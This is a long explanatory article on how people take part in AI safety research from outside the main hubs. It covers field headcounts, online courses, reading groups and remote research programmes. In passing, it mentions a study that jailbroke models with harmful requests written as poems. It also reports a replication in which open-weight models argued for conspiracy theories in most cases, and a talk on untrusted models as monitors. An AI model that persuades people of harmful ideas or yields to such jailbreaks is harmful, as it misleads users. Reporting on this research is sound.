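# Remote work and distributed participation in AI safety research

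## What remote participation means in AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep highly capable artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some researchers train models to do what their makers intend (alignment). Others examine the computations inside a model (interpretability), test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network (evaluation), or work out what rules governments and companies should adopt. Most organisations that pay for this work have offices in a few cities, mainly around San Francisco and in London. Remote participation means doing the work, or learning to do it, while living somewhere else.

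People disagree about what counts as AI safety research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defines it as work aimed at "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and places discrimination and loss of privacy under AI ethics. Silva adopts this division to criticise it, noting that only 11% of the safety papers in the sample mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The division matters to newcomers because, in Silva's view, the risk frameworks that AI companies publish also shape which research can get funding.

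Companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all employ safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of divisions within work on responsible AI, collected papers from 35 labs, including companies such as Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Staff from the Japanese and Korean governments' safety institutes contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), as did people from Shanghai AI Lab and India's technology ministry. Some researchers belong to no such institution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, as "Independent".

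### How big the field is, and where it sits

The most recent full headcount, from September 2025, put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler listed every organisation he could find and estimated the relevant staff of each from its website. Readers objected that this method misses academics who work full-time on safety without calling it that, and can include staff at broad institutes who spend their time on other questions. The compiler largely agreed, so the figure is a better measure of the people at AI safety organisations than of everyone doing the research.

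Other estimates are broadly similar. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated 400 in January 2023, up from an earlier 300. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number for alignment and control alone at "probably around 1,000". That is well above the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on how each source defines the field.

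A larger attempt followed in spring 2026, when MATS, which runs the best-known in-person fellowship, commissioned a map of the whole field, with headcounts and budgets, for publication later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written afterwards by the contractor who did the mapping, reports that some people were listed in senior roles at several organisations. Contractors were just as hard to assign to an organisation, and the count left out the contractor who made it. Because headcounts start from staff lists, they are likely to miss a good share of the people who work remotely on contracts, grants or their own time.

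Silva had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Much of this growth comes from outside the organisations in the headcounts. A separate classification of papers from two large machine-learning conferences in 2026 found 954 safety papers with readable full text, of which only 150 had a tie to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the classifiers' list. That list was surely incomplete, and authors without a listed tie may still live in or near San Francisco, where there are many university researchers. Still, people can publish safety research without joining the small community covered by the headcounts, and most authors apparently do.

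A hub is a city or district where many AI safety organisations, researchers and funders work close together. The main hubs are London and the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley and San Francisco. Washington, D.C. matters for policy, and Oxford and Cambridge have long-standing university groups. Boston, New York, Toronto and Singapore are smaller, and opinions differ on whether they count as hubs. *Dorms for AI Safety*, an essay by someone who lives between London and Beijing, lists London, San Francisco and "maybe Singapore". It complains that China has no central hub, despite having several safety organisations, and that people do not flock there as they do to Berkeley.

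Hubs depend heavily on shared workspaces. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI put people from many organisations under one roof. According to *Introducing the Mox Guest Program*, Mox, a coworking space and incubator in San Francisco, is open to staff of partner organisations and invites safety researchers visiting from elsewhere to get in touch. Established groups are also expanding in hubs. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reported in its review of 2025 that it had tried co-working space in a new London office and planned a larger presence in Washington.

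Some much smaller groups are also called hubs. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which runs discussion groups and courses for students. Lisbon and Singapore also have hubs, both founded by outsiders with local help. In *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, the Lisbon founder recalls, "These people were already there, they just needed somewhere to go." In Toronto, more than 30 people use a 24-hour office that has operated since January 2025, according to *Announcing Trajectory Labs*. Spaces like this give remote researchers company, but they do not bring many employers and funders within walking distance. People disagree about whether the field should found more of them.

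### Four situations that people confuse

A remote researcher does AI safety research while living outside the hubs, whether on a salary, on a grant or unpaid. An independent researcher has no employer or university post directing their research, and often works on a grant. Some people are both, but a grant-holder based in Berkeley is only independent, and an engineer in Denver employed by a London institute is only remote.

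Advice about "working remotely in AI safety" often fails to distinguish between four situations that have little in common besides video calls. The descriptions below are typical, but individual cases vary.

| Situation | Colleagues | Money | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote employee of a hub organisation | A full team, most of whom see each other daily without the employee | Salary | Internal documents and meetings, but little of the talk around them |
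| Member of an organisation with no central office | A full team, all at a distance | Salary or stipend, as long as the organisation can raise funds | The same written channels for every member |
| Independent researcher far from any hub | Whoever agrees to correspond | Grants, computing credits, savings or another job | Public papers and forums, plus personal contacts |
| Part-time volunteer in an online programme | A small team and a mentor or project lead, for a few months | Usually none | Whatever the mentor and team pass on while the programme lasts |

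A remote employee of an organisation with an office and a member of an organisation without one may have identical days, but decisions happen in different places. If nine people share a room in Berkeley and the tenth joins by video from Warsaw, the nine will settle some questions at lunch and the tenth will hear the result. When all ten are remote, they have to discuss things in writing or on a call, where everyone can follow. EleutherAI, one of the 35 labs in the list above, began this way in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a Discord chat server. The drawback is that a group without an office has no neighbouring organisations whose work its members might overhear.

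Employment also gives remote researchers an affiliation that others recognise. At Mox, for example, people at partner organisations ask their organisation for guest access, so a remote employee visiting San Francisco can have a desk and introductions waiting. An independent researcher has to write ahead and explain who they are.

Independent researchers get funding from different sources for different expenses. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines invited applications for credits worth up to $50,000 on its platform, Tinker, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). These credits cover experiments but not living costs, which require another source, such as the stipends that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, pays to some researchers.

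Information is harder to get from outside a hub. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes months of applying for positions in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". In December 2026 Garg published an analysis of the projects on offer at four programmes, reasoning that each one is a clue to what senior researchers think is worth trying. This is a sensible method for someone who can't easily ask those researchers directly. A junior employee in a hub can ask a senior colleague the same question and also learn which of the advertised projects are already out of date.

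The volunteer's position is the easiest to enter and the shortest-lived. For a few months, an online programme provides teammates, a defined question, and an experienced mentor who reads drafts, all of which an independent researcher may spend a year looking for. When the programme ends, the volunteer has a project to show but must rely on public papers and forums again, unless the team carries on or the mentor stays in touch.

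Real arrangements blur these distinctions. Silva's paper grew out of a fellowship at the organisation Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and lists a first author in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and a co-author at a research institute in New York. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), the MATS Residency pays a salary for 6 to 24 months to people who pursue their own research agenda with a high degree of independence. Residents must spend at least a third of that time at a MATS office in London, Berkeley or Washington. Applicants for a post advertised as "remote" or "independent" may therefore want to ask who sets the work, who pays and for how long, and how many weeks a year they would be expected to spend in a hub.

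### How participation moved online

AI safety was partly an online field before it had many offices.

- 2009: LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, opens, and people with no academic post can argue there with the few who already worry about advanced AI.
- 2015 to 2017: After years in which the field was close to empty, the first technical research directions appear in quick succession, on the timeline in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.
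- 2018: The AI Alignment Forum gives researchers a public place for technical posts, and AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams, holds its first camp in person.
- 2020: The pandemic pushes AI Safety Camp online, and later camps mostly stay there.
- 2021: AGI Safety Fundamentals takes small groups through a shared reading list by video call and becomes the model for later online courses.
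- 2025: The field passes a thousand full-time people, and new workspaces open outside the main hubs, Toronto's among them.
- 2026: Research fellowships expect to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in a single year, about twice the headcount of the whole field in 2025.

The last entry makes distance a greater disadvantage. While the field was tiny, a stranger who wrote a good forum post could expect the right dozen people to read it. Now that thousands of trained newcomers are looking for mentors and jobs, a person without a local reputation competes for attention with many others who have one.

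### The steps from a distance

Someone who starts far from a hub first has to learn the field, which they can do in a cohort course, where a small group meets on a fixed schedule with a facilitator. They then join a project, often through a remote research programme, a part-time online scheme that places newcomers in a team with a mentor or project lead for a few months. The project should end in something public, because a researcher whom nobody has watched at work has little else to show an employer or funder. Throughout, they also need to stay informed, since some of what people in the hubs know is published late or never.

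After a first project, researchers need to get paid, by grant or otherwise, and to keep working through months without feedback. Many eventually want a job, and have to find out which employers will hire someone who doesn't relocate. Few people go through these steps in strict order. For example, an experienced security engineer may get a job before publishing anything, while a student may publish twice before being paid.

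Researchers, organisers, funders and employers also need to judge whether remote routes produce careers and useful research, or mainly attract people who would have succeeded anyway. Researchers have to decide whether to move to a hub, visit for a few weeks a year or stay at home, and many decide more than once as their work, family and visa prospects change.

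## Learning the field online: cohort courses and reading groups

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022 with its head office in London and a second office in San Francisco, runs free online courses that are a common first step into the field for people in places like Denver or Warsaw. The courses began in 2021 as video-call groups called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and for some years went by the name AI Safety Fundamentals. By its own count, BlueDot now has more than 10,000 alumni. It also puts the reading online, so anyone can study it alone, but applicants compete for a place in a group and access to the alumni community.

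### How a cohort course runs

BlueDot Impact offers four cohort courses, each taking 25 to 40 hours. It recommends that most people start with AGI Strategy. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) The other courses cover technical safety, the governance of the most capable models, and biosecurity. Newcomers can take a 90-minute self-paced course first.

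In spring 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to the governance course. Staff thought most of the rejected governance applicants had picked the wrong course, because they wanted help with corporate compliance or with bias in hiring software. Effort counted for more than credentials. The staff describe rejecting people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word answers, and accepting people with modest titles who were already writing, building things or applying for jobs. They also want a plan more specific than "apply for fellowships", a phrase they see in dozens of applications every round. Applicants can show most of this as easily from a small town as from Berkeley, though the staff also look for "going to events", which is harder from a small town.

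BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, and participants can cover the same content over six weeks at five hours a week or in six days at five hours a day. For each unit, they read and write on their own for two to three hours, then join about eight peers and a facilitator on Zoom for two hours. Successful applicants submit their availability, and BlueDot, which runs many groups across time zones, tries to match them with one. The intensive version suits people who can take a week off. It may also suit people in awkward time zones, who might find six late nights easier than late nights spread over six weeks.

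The reading can take longer than expected. *Technical AI Safety* allots 50 minutes to choosing good training data, 70 to teaching a model right from wrong and 85 to further techniques in its unit on training safer models, almost three and a half hours in total. In the next unit, on detecting danger, participants choose whether to study Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Facilitators answer technical questions, challenge weak arguments and connect the reading to current research rather than lecturing. They also keep the conversation moving, which matters more on video than in person because it is easy to sit through a Zoom call without speaking. BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators in 2022 and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. It later hired Teaching Fellows, who must run a mock discussion to get the job, work at least half time and lead five to ten groups each.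 It also began recording attendance and closing poorly attended groups so that the remaining participants could join livelier ones.

BlueDot Impact's course pages don't list enrolment per round or by country, but its posts from spring 2026 give some indication of where participants are. Organisers in Poland had referred dozens of people to the courses, and a group in Buenos Aires had received money to run one locally. Participants had submitted projects that tested models in Uzbek and Indonesian.

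Those projects came from the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, which people can apply for after the technical course. It takes another 30 hours, and each participant produces a small piece of research or engineering with weekly help from a mentor. BlueDot's small grants can cover computing costs. In the January 2026 round, Mutalib Begmuratov planned to replicate a study that attacked models with harmful requests written as poems. The paper left out too much detail, and a beginner working alone could easily have spent the whole five weeks on it. After talking to a mentor, Begmuratov switched to a study by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, on whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Four open-weight models attempted to argue for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases, in line with the original result.

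The next steps after a course are mostly outside BlueDot's online programme. Graduates get a Slack workspace where people post job leads, and BlueDot offers introductions to hiring managers and help with applications to fellowships, many of them in person. BlueDot has taught thousands of people by video, but its own newer programmes are in person, evidently because it thinks some things are worth travelling for. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists the Deep Field Fellowship for February and March 2027, which brings people to San Francisco for eight weeks with flights, housing and food covered. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a four-day residential course for 24 people that BlueDot tried in Berkeley in late summer 2026, with debates, one-to-one conversations and feedback on participants' career plans.

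### Reading groups

Reading groups are less structured than courses. Members read a paper each week and meet by video to discuss it. Most groups are open to anyone and have no syllabus or end date. Because they follow new research, they are more useful to people who already know the basics, from a course or elsewhere, while a course covers the field once, in a sensible order, for people who don't yet know what to read.

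The AI Safety Evals Reading Group, which studies tests of what models can do and how they behave, began in spring 2025. BlueDot Impact sponsors the group, but volunteers and small-grant holders have run it independently. BlueDot's *AI Safety Evals* (2025) announced hour-long Zoom meetings every other week, with a 20-minute presentation and 40 minutes of discussion. The group's log lists 61 sessions between April 2025 and early August 2026. From June 2025 it met every Tuesday except around Thanksgiving and the new year. In late October 2026 the group, now listed on its schedule as the BlueDot Evals Reading Group, was still booking presenters.

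Its log also shows how a newcomer can become a colleague. In 15 of the 61 sessions, an author of the paper presented it, so attendees could question someone who had done the work. Morgan Sinclaire presented other people's papers four times, starting in May 2025, and in April 2026 presented one of Sinclaire's own, on using untrusted AI models as monitors. Nange Sam gave a talk in July 2026 and was co-hosting by October. The group had already changed its main host that year, a point at which volunteer groups often shut down.

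The AISafety.com Reading Group has probably been running since at least 2017. *AI Safety Reading Group*, an early notice on LessWrong, announces a meeting on Wednesday 1 February, a date that fits that year. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327* shows that the group had reached its 327th session by September 2025. It meets on Thursday evenings, European time, in an online space called Gathertown. According to *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, meetings begin with small talk and introductions, then the host summarises the text for half an hour, and the group discusses it and decides what to read next. A later *AI Safety Reading Group* notice lists Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, among past guests. The group met every two weeks for a time around 2021 and later went back to weekly meetings.

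Both groups ask one person to prepare and assume that others may not have. That is probably the main reason they have lasted. *Why are reading groups and journal clubs bad so often?*, an essay by an organiser of biosecurity groups, describes the usual failure: two people skimmed the text, two never opened it, and somebody asks what surprised everyone. *Why are reading groups and journal clubs bad so often?* offers four remedies:

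| Structure | How much members must read | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Two people talk through the text | All of it, since neither can hide | A pair who trust each other |
| Everyone has a role, such as summariser or question-writer | Enough to fill the role | About six regulars |
| One person presents | Little, except for the presenter | Up to about 15 |
| The group reads together in silence, then talks | Nothing in advance | People with no spare time |

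The presenter model is the practical choice for an open online group, where the host doesn't know who will come. The weekly AI Governance Club uses it on a smaller scale, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club* promises a short summary for people who haven't had time to read the paper. The drawback is that most members read less than they would on a course. Yan, who helps run a weekly club for AI engineers, estimates that people who skip the reading lose about 80% of the value of the discussion. By November 2024 that club had met every week for 18 months, which Yan, in *How to Run a Weekly Paper Club (and Build a Learning Community)*, attributes to habits that take little effort. The club always meets at the same time. At the start of each session the host asks for a volunteer to lead the next one, and a core of regulars steps in when nobody volunteers. The club records the presentation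 but not the discussion, so that people will talk about things they have learned at work.

Medical journal clubs, which are a kind of reading group, have a longer record. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Web-Based International Journal Club for Ketamine* also credits a steady schedule and recommends asking people to turn their cameras on. On average, about 51 people attended live, though attendance varied widely between sessions. *Medical Physics Leadership Academy Journal Club (Leadership Club) program* reports that 80% of registrations for a virtual club for medical physicists led to attendance, and that the share of attendees who came more than once rose from 54% in the first year to 69% in the second. Neither club had a comparison group, so these habits are reasonable to copy but untested.

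*Do community medicine residency trainees learn through journal club?*, a study at a medical university in Pakistan, uses a stricter test of a healthy club. The club must have run for more than two years without lapsing, and over half the expected audience must attend. The AISafety.com group easily passes the first part, and the evals group will reach two years in spring 2027. The second part means little for a group that anyone may join and nobody has to attend.

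Reading groups often dwindle without anyone knowing why. In Oregon State University's *Alignment Reading Group Feedback*, an organiser tells a mailing list that attendance has dropped and asks whether the Friday slot or the heavy focus on interpretability is to blame. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, which met on Discord, avoided the problem of topic choice by shortlisting four or five papers a week and letting members vote.

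Some reading groups resemble courses. The online *AI Safety Philosophy Reading Group* takes applications and places people in groups of six or seven that meet with a facilitator for 90 minutes a week. The reading is required and takes up to three hours. People who stop doing the work when nobody expects it will probably learn more in a group like this than in an open one.

### What became of the 2022 participants

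The best evidence on how an online course affects careers comes from BlueDot's 2022 alignment course. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and the course cost about £440 per student. Staff later compared what those 342 people were doing when they applied with what they were doing about two years later. From CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application answers, they judged that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they applied. For the follow-up, they searched each person's online presence for signs of safety work and sent out a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 people working more or less full-time on AI safety, which they reported as 37%.

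The 36% share (123 out of 342) is out of everyone who received an offer. BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended in 2022, so the 342 include an unknown number of people who dropped out or never came. The share would probably be higher among people who finished.

Other choices probably raise BlueDot's estimate. BlueDot ran the course and also decided who counted as working on AI safety, and it searched more thoroughly the second time by adding a survey. Most importantly, it had no comparison group. The field was growing quickly, and 85 of the 105 additional people had written in their applications that they wanted to work in it. Hilton estimated that the whole field had about 400 people in January 2023. If 123 people in the field a year later had taken the course, then either a large share of newcomers passed through it or BlueDot counted more generously than Hilton did. If a large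 share of newcomers did take the course, many people in the field would be alumni whether or not it had helped them.

BlueDot could have made a rough comparison with little effort by looking up the 108 applicants who received no offer. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but a small gap in outcomes would still have been informative. BlueDot now rejects more than half of applicants to some courses, so it has a much larger pool to check, including people who only just missed out.

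Of the 105, BlueDot identified 20 who had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. It claimed only to have helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

The total cost is £150,480 (£440 × 342). The cost per additional person depends almost entirely on how many of the 105 are attributed to the course.

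| Credit given to the course | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| All of the change | 105 | about £1,430 |
| Half | 52.5 | about £2,870 |
| The 20 with no earlier interest | 20 | about £7,520 |
| One in ten | 10.5 | about £14,330 |

The last figure is close to $20,000, the smallest grant BlueDot now gives to a single person changing career, so the course looks like good value even on a sceptical reading. But the study does not rule out a share smaller than one in ten. The calculation also leaves out participants' own time and whatever other programmes spent on the same people afterwards. However, a headcount misses any gain from people entering the field sooner. If the course brought each of the other 85 in six months early, that would add about 42 years of work, though the evidence for any speed-up comes from participants' answers to a BlueDot survey.

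### The claim that a quarter find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact's website now makes a different claim, that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The claim comes without definitions of a graduate or an impactful role. A graduate might be anyone who attended a session or only someone who finished, and an impactful role might be a permanent job at a safety organisation, an unpaid fellowship, or a government post that touches on AI. The claim also leaves out which courses and years it covers, how many people answered, and whether it counts people who already had such a role.

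The figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, more than twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 headcount, but BlueDot Impact says hundreds of alumni now work on making AI go well. The claim could still be true if it covers only recent courses, if most of the 10,000 never graduated, or if "impactful" includes far more than AI safety. The totals are also uncertain. In July 2026 a summary of BlueDot Impact's work put the number trained at over 5,000, although a post in April had described a community of more than 8,000.

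Admissions would produce much of the result even if the teaching did nothing, because BlueDot Impact selects people who are about to change career. It tells applicants to ask themselves whether they will act on the course "fully within six months", and looks for people who are already applying for jobs. Because of this selection effect, the 25% does not mean that an applicant has a one-in-four chance. The figure is even less informative for someone who does not intend to relocate, because it does not count remote roles separately. To make it useful, BlueDot would need to publish its definition, the response rate, how many people had such a role at the start, and the same figure for applicants it turned down.

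### What thirty hours of discussion leaves out

A discussion course teaches people the field's main problems and how researchers think about them. Nobody on the course checks how well participants write code or choose experiments, skills that make up much of what a research team hires for.

A project sprint gives only a little practice. In March 2026 a member of staff wrote on BlueDot Impact's blog that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, and told participants to have AI agents write all their code. Participants should instead work on what the post calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from surprising results, which develops only through many attempts. This is sensible advice for a sprint, and the post argues that the most productive safety researchers already use AI to code. Its weak point is that participants are supposed to check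 that the code does what they intended by questioning the same model until they feel confident. A beginner who can't read the code needs an independent check, such as an experienced engineer reviewing it with them.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, tried to supply that supervision outside the hubs while letting participants keep their jobs. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 weeks from March to May 2025. Participants met in their own city every Saturday from 9.30 to 5 for an hour's lecture, followed by programming in pairs. A teaching assistant helped both cities remotely. They followed the curriculum of ARENA, an intensive five-week course in the engineering behind alignment research. Covering all of it part-time would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA left out reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), which several participants wished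 had been included. The last three weeks went to projects. The Saturdays alone came to about 100 hours, more than three times the length of BlueDot's technical course.

TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Participants each paid a deposit of AU$150 and got back AU$165 if they completed the course. On average, the finishers estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of getting through the ARENA material alone, and nine of them put it at 30% or less. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from people who had just enjoyed a course, but they fit the common experience of abandoning self-study. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to work in AI safety than before, and one, who found the material too hard, was less motivated.

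By the time the organisers reported, one participant had an offer from a research programme, three had part-time safety roles that came directly out of their projects, and one was turning a project into a paper. These results are encouraging for a group of 21, but the group was too small and the period too short to show how TARA compares with other routes. The programme cost AU$18,880, about AU$900 per participant, with free venues and with volunteers doing work that a larger version would have to pay for. The organisers acknowledged that pairs of very different ability held each other back and that participants got too little help with next steps.

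TARA's design is useful for other cities because only the expert had to be remote. Many places have a group of people who want to learn but may lack someone who can debug an interpretability experiment. One teaching assistant served two cities by video, and the organisers estimated that each extra participant would cost about AU$380 until they needed a second assistant.

### Choosing a course, and knowing when to stop

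The right choice depends on what a person can't yet do. Someone who can't explain how interpretability differs from evaluations should take an introductory discussion course. An engineer who can explain the difference but has never examined a model's internals would gain more from a supervised coding course like TARA, or from working through ARENA's exercises with a friend. Someone who can already do both should work on a project.

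Useful things to know before applying are the local time of the live session, who leads it, how many people finish the course, and whether it ends in a piece of work that others can see. A list of famous employers on a course page is little help, since participants may have worked there before they enrolled.

Dropping out is the most obvious sign that a course isn't working, and it usually starts with arriving unprepared. Missing two discussions in a six-unit course means missing a third of the teaching. If the rest of the group has stopped turning up, it makes sense to ask for a transfer, which BlueDot allows when someone's availability changes. A participant who has stopped attending may find a smaller commitment, such as a two-person reading group, more realistic than trying the same format again. Organisers can learn more from attendance at each session than from satisfaction scores,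 because people who leave rarely fill in the final survey.

Taking too many courses is a hard mistake to notice because each one feels like progress. A course offers a timetable and friendly company, but its certificate gives an employer or funder very little information. Even BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses, warns AGI Strategy graduates that they may need more time if the governance course is their main next step, and prefers those who have started building or writing something. A person who has finished two courses but has no public work would do better to spend the next six weeks replicating a paper, as Begmuratov did, or to apply to a remote research programme, which provides a team and a research question.

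## Joining a remote research programme

Remote research programmes differ mainly in who chooses the research question. In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, an established researcher proposes a project and supervises a few mentees. At AI Safety Camp, a project lead, who may be only slightly more experienced than the others, recruits a team and works in it. Apart Research, a nonprofit, lets anyone bring an idea to a weekend hackathon and then helps the most promising teams continue.

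| | SPAR | AI Safety Camp | Apart Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 to 20 hours a week | 10 hours a week | A full weekend, then 10 to 30 hours a week in the fellowship |
| Length | 3 months, with the option to extend | 3 months | 2 days, then 7 to 8 weeks, then 4 to 8 months |
| Selection | Mentors choose from written answers and interviews | Project leads choose their teams | Open entry, then by the quality of the weekend's work |
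| Supervision | A mentor, for 2 to 10 hours a week | A lead who works in the team, with weekly meetings | Recorded talks at the weekend, feedback sessions afterwards |
| Output | Two reports, a talk or poster, often a paper | Varies by project | A short write-up, then a paper |
| Pay | None | None, apart from some low-income stipends | Prizes, with stipends on request in some fellowships |

### SPAR: a mentor with a project

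Kairos, which runs SPAR, recruits mentors first, typically looking for people with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Each mentor proposes a project, and applicants then browse the list. In the spring 2026 round, applications were open from 17 December to 14 January, decisions came out in the first week of February, and the research ran from 16 February to 16 May. Over those 13 weeks, a mentee working five hours a week would put in about 65 hours, and one working 20 hours a week would put in 260, so it helps to agree on the hours before accepting a place.

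Applicants fill in a general form and then answer questions set by each mentor. Undergraduates and mid-career professionals can both apply, and many mentees have never done research, though some projects need particular skills. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes the process from the applicant's side. yeedrag, who already had a first-author conference paper, spent eight hours applying to five projects for autumn 2025 and another hour in interviews with two mentors. yeedrag was then rejected from every project by email. Both mentors wrote to ask what had happened, apparently because of a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and after a conversation with Kairos yeedrag got a place. A rejected applicant whose interview went well loses nothing by writing to the mentor.

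SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far. It had expected to take a little over 200 mentees in autumn 2025, but Kairos reports that SPAR took 309, in 55 countries, or just under four per project. At the same ratio, the spring 2026 round would have had about 500. In January 2026 SPAR told applicants there would probably not be another round until the autumn. The Effective Altruism movement's jobs page, the *Opportunities Board*, listed a call for autumn 2026 mentors with a deadline of 17 July.

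About 18% of applicants got into SPAR's autumn 2025 round, according to yeedrag. With 309 mentees, that implies roughly 1,700 applicants, close to the 1,500 applications that Kairos has given for an unnamed round. People who applied to more projects were much more likely to get a place. SPAR reports acceptance rates of 13% for one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. If people in these groups typically sent 1.5, 4 and 8 applications, the chance per application was about 9%, 5% and 5%. People who apply to only one or two projects probably choose those that suit them best. Additional applications still improved the chance of a place, and most of the work on the general form needs doing only once.

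Every SPAR team must submit a midterm and a final report, according to Effective Altruism's *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for the programme. Teams also present at an online Demo Day, attended by staff from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes there in one year. SPAR says that most projects lead to a paper or preprint with mentees as co-authors. Preprints don't need a reviewer's approval, but some SPAR papers have been accepted at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

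SPAR said in early 2025 that it did not pay mentors or mentees, though it covered computing costs for some projects. The lack of pay makes the programme easiest for students and for people whose jobs leave them a few free evenings.

### AI Safety Camp: a team and a project lead

The eleventh AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects. Applicants choose a project or fill in one generic application for all of them, and the project leads then pick their teams. A team usually has three to five people, including the lead. Everyone commits ten hours a week and joins a weekly meeting, so a team of four puts in about 520 hours over 13 weeks. One full-time fellow works about as many hours in the same period, which is a sensible guide to how big the team's research question should be.

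AI Safety Camp differs from SPAR mainly in the lead's role. It accepts research leads who are at least a year into a doctorate or have completed a programme such as MATS or an earlier camp, and it requires every lead to take an active part in the project. One organiser has explained that these lower requirements allow the camp to run many more projects than a programme that depends on a few famous mentors. The organiser also acknowledged the drawback that some leads are learning to run a project while their team learns to do research.

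Projects are not limited to technical research. One project in the eleventh camp aimed to start a YouTube channel of short videos, and another studied how to build mass movements for responsible AI. Erik Leklem, who was leaving a US government career in national security, took part in the second and says the camp helped push him towards AI safety. He wrote this on the camp's fundraising page, which is more likely to feature satisfied participants than disappointed ones.

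On that page, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition, including up to $1,000 per project for software and computing. The organisers have also set aside money for low-income stipends. Applications to join a team in the next camp closed on 29 November 2026, according to cleverhack. The previous round also closed in late November, so the next chance will probably be in autumn 2027.

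### Apart Research: a weekend first

People start at Apart Research with a weekend hackathon. They can take part from anywhere, although some hackathons also have a local venue. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* describes one scheduled for 9am to 9pm GMT on a Saturday and Sunday at the end of January 2026, with recorded talks and a $2,000 prize pool. Winners could also get fast-track access to three routes for continuing their work, including Apart's own fellowship.

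Promising teams can move on to the Studio, where they spend two to three weeks turning the weekend's work into a proper write-up. Teams that get through that stage join a five-week programme. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, staff hold feedback sessions in a Discord voice channel, and members fill in a short progress form every week. Apart invites the teams with the most suitable proposals to its fellowship, where they work part-time for several months towards a published paper.

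Apart Research argues that this route finds talent efficiently because people can show what they can do without disrupting their careers. This helps people with ordinary CVs and no references. But a weekend format favours those who work fast and can spare 24 hours, and few worthwhile research questions can be answered in that time.

Few participants in Apart Research's hackathons become fellows. Apart's *About* page lists more than 8,700 participants in over 50 hackathons, more than 1,700 submitted projects, over 100 fellows and more than 60 publications. That is about five participants for every submission and a little over one fellow for every hundred participants. The share who become fellows would be higher if Apart counted each person once, since some people enter several hackathons.

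In some of Apart's fellowships, a partner organisation now sets the research agenda, so fellows no longer bring their own question. One of these, in 2026, covered the automatic writing of software with mathematical guarantees of security. According to Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, it was unpaid by default, but offered a stipend to anyone who needed one to take part and accepted people with full-time jobs if they could spare eight hours a week. By contrast, Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a full-time, in-person Apart Fellowship lasting six to eight weeks, with only the mentors remote. Remote applicants may want to check which version is on offer.

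### How many new researchers AI Safety Camp produces

Arb Research, a consultancy, produced the most careful estimate for any of these programmes in an assessment of AI Safety Camp commissioned by the camp's organisers. Arb reasoned that a short, part-time camp could do little to make experienced researchers more productive, and would mainly contribute by bringing in people who would not otherwise have joined the field. Arb therefore tried to count those people.

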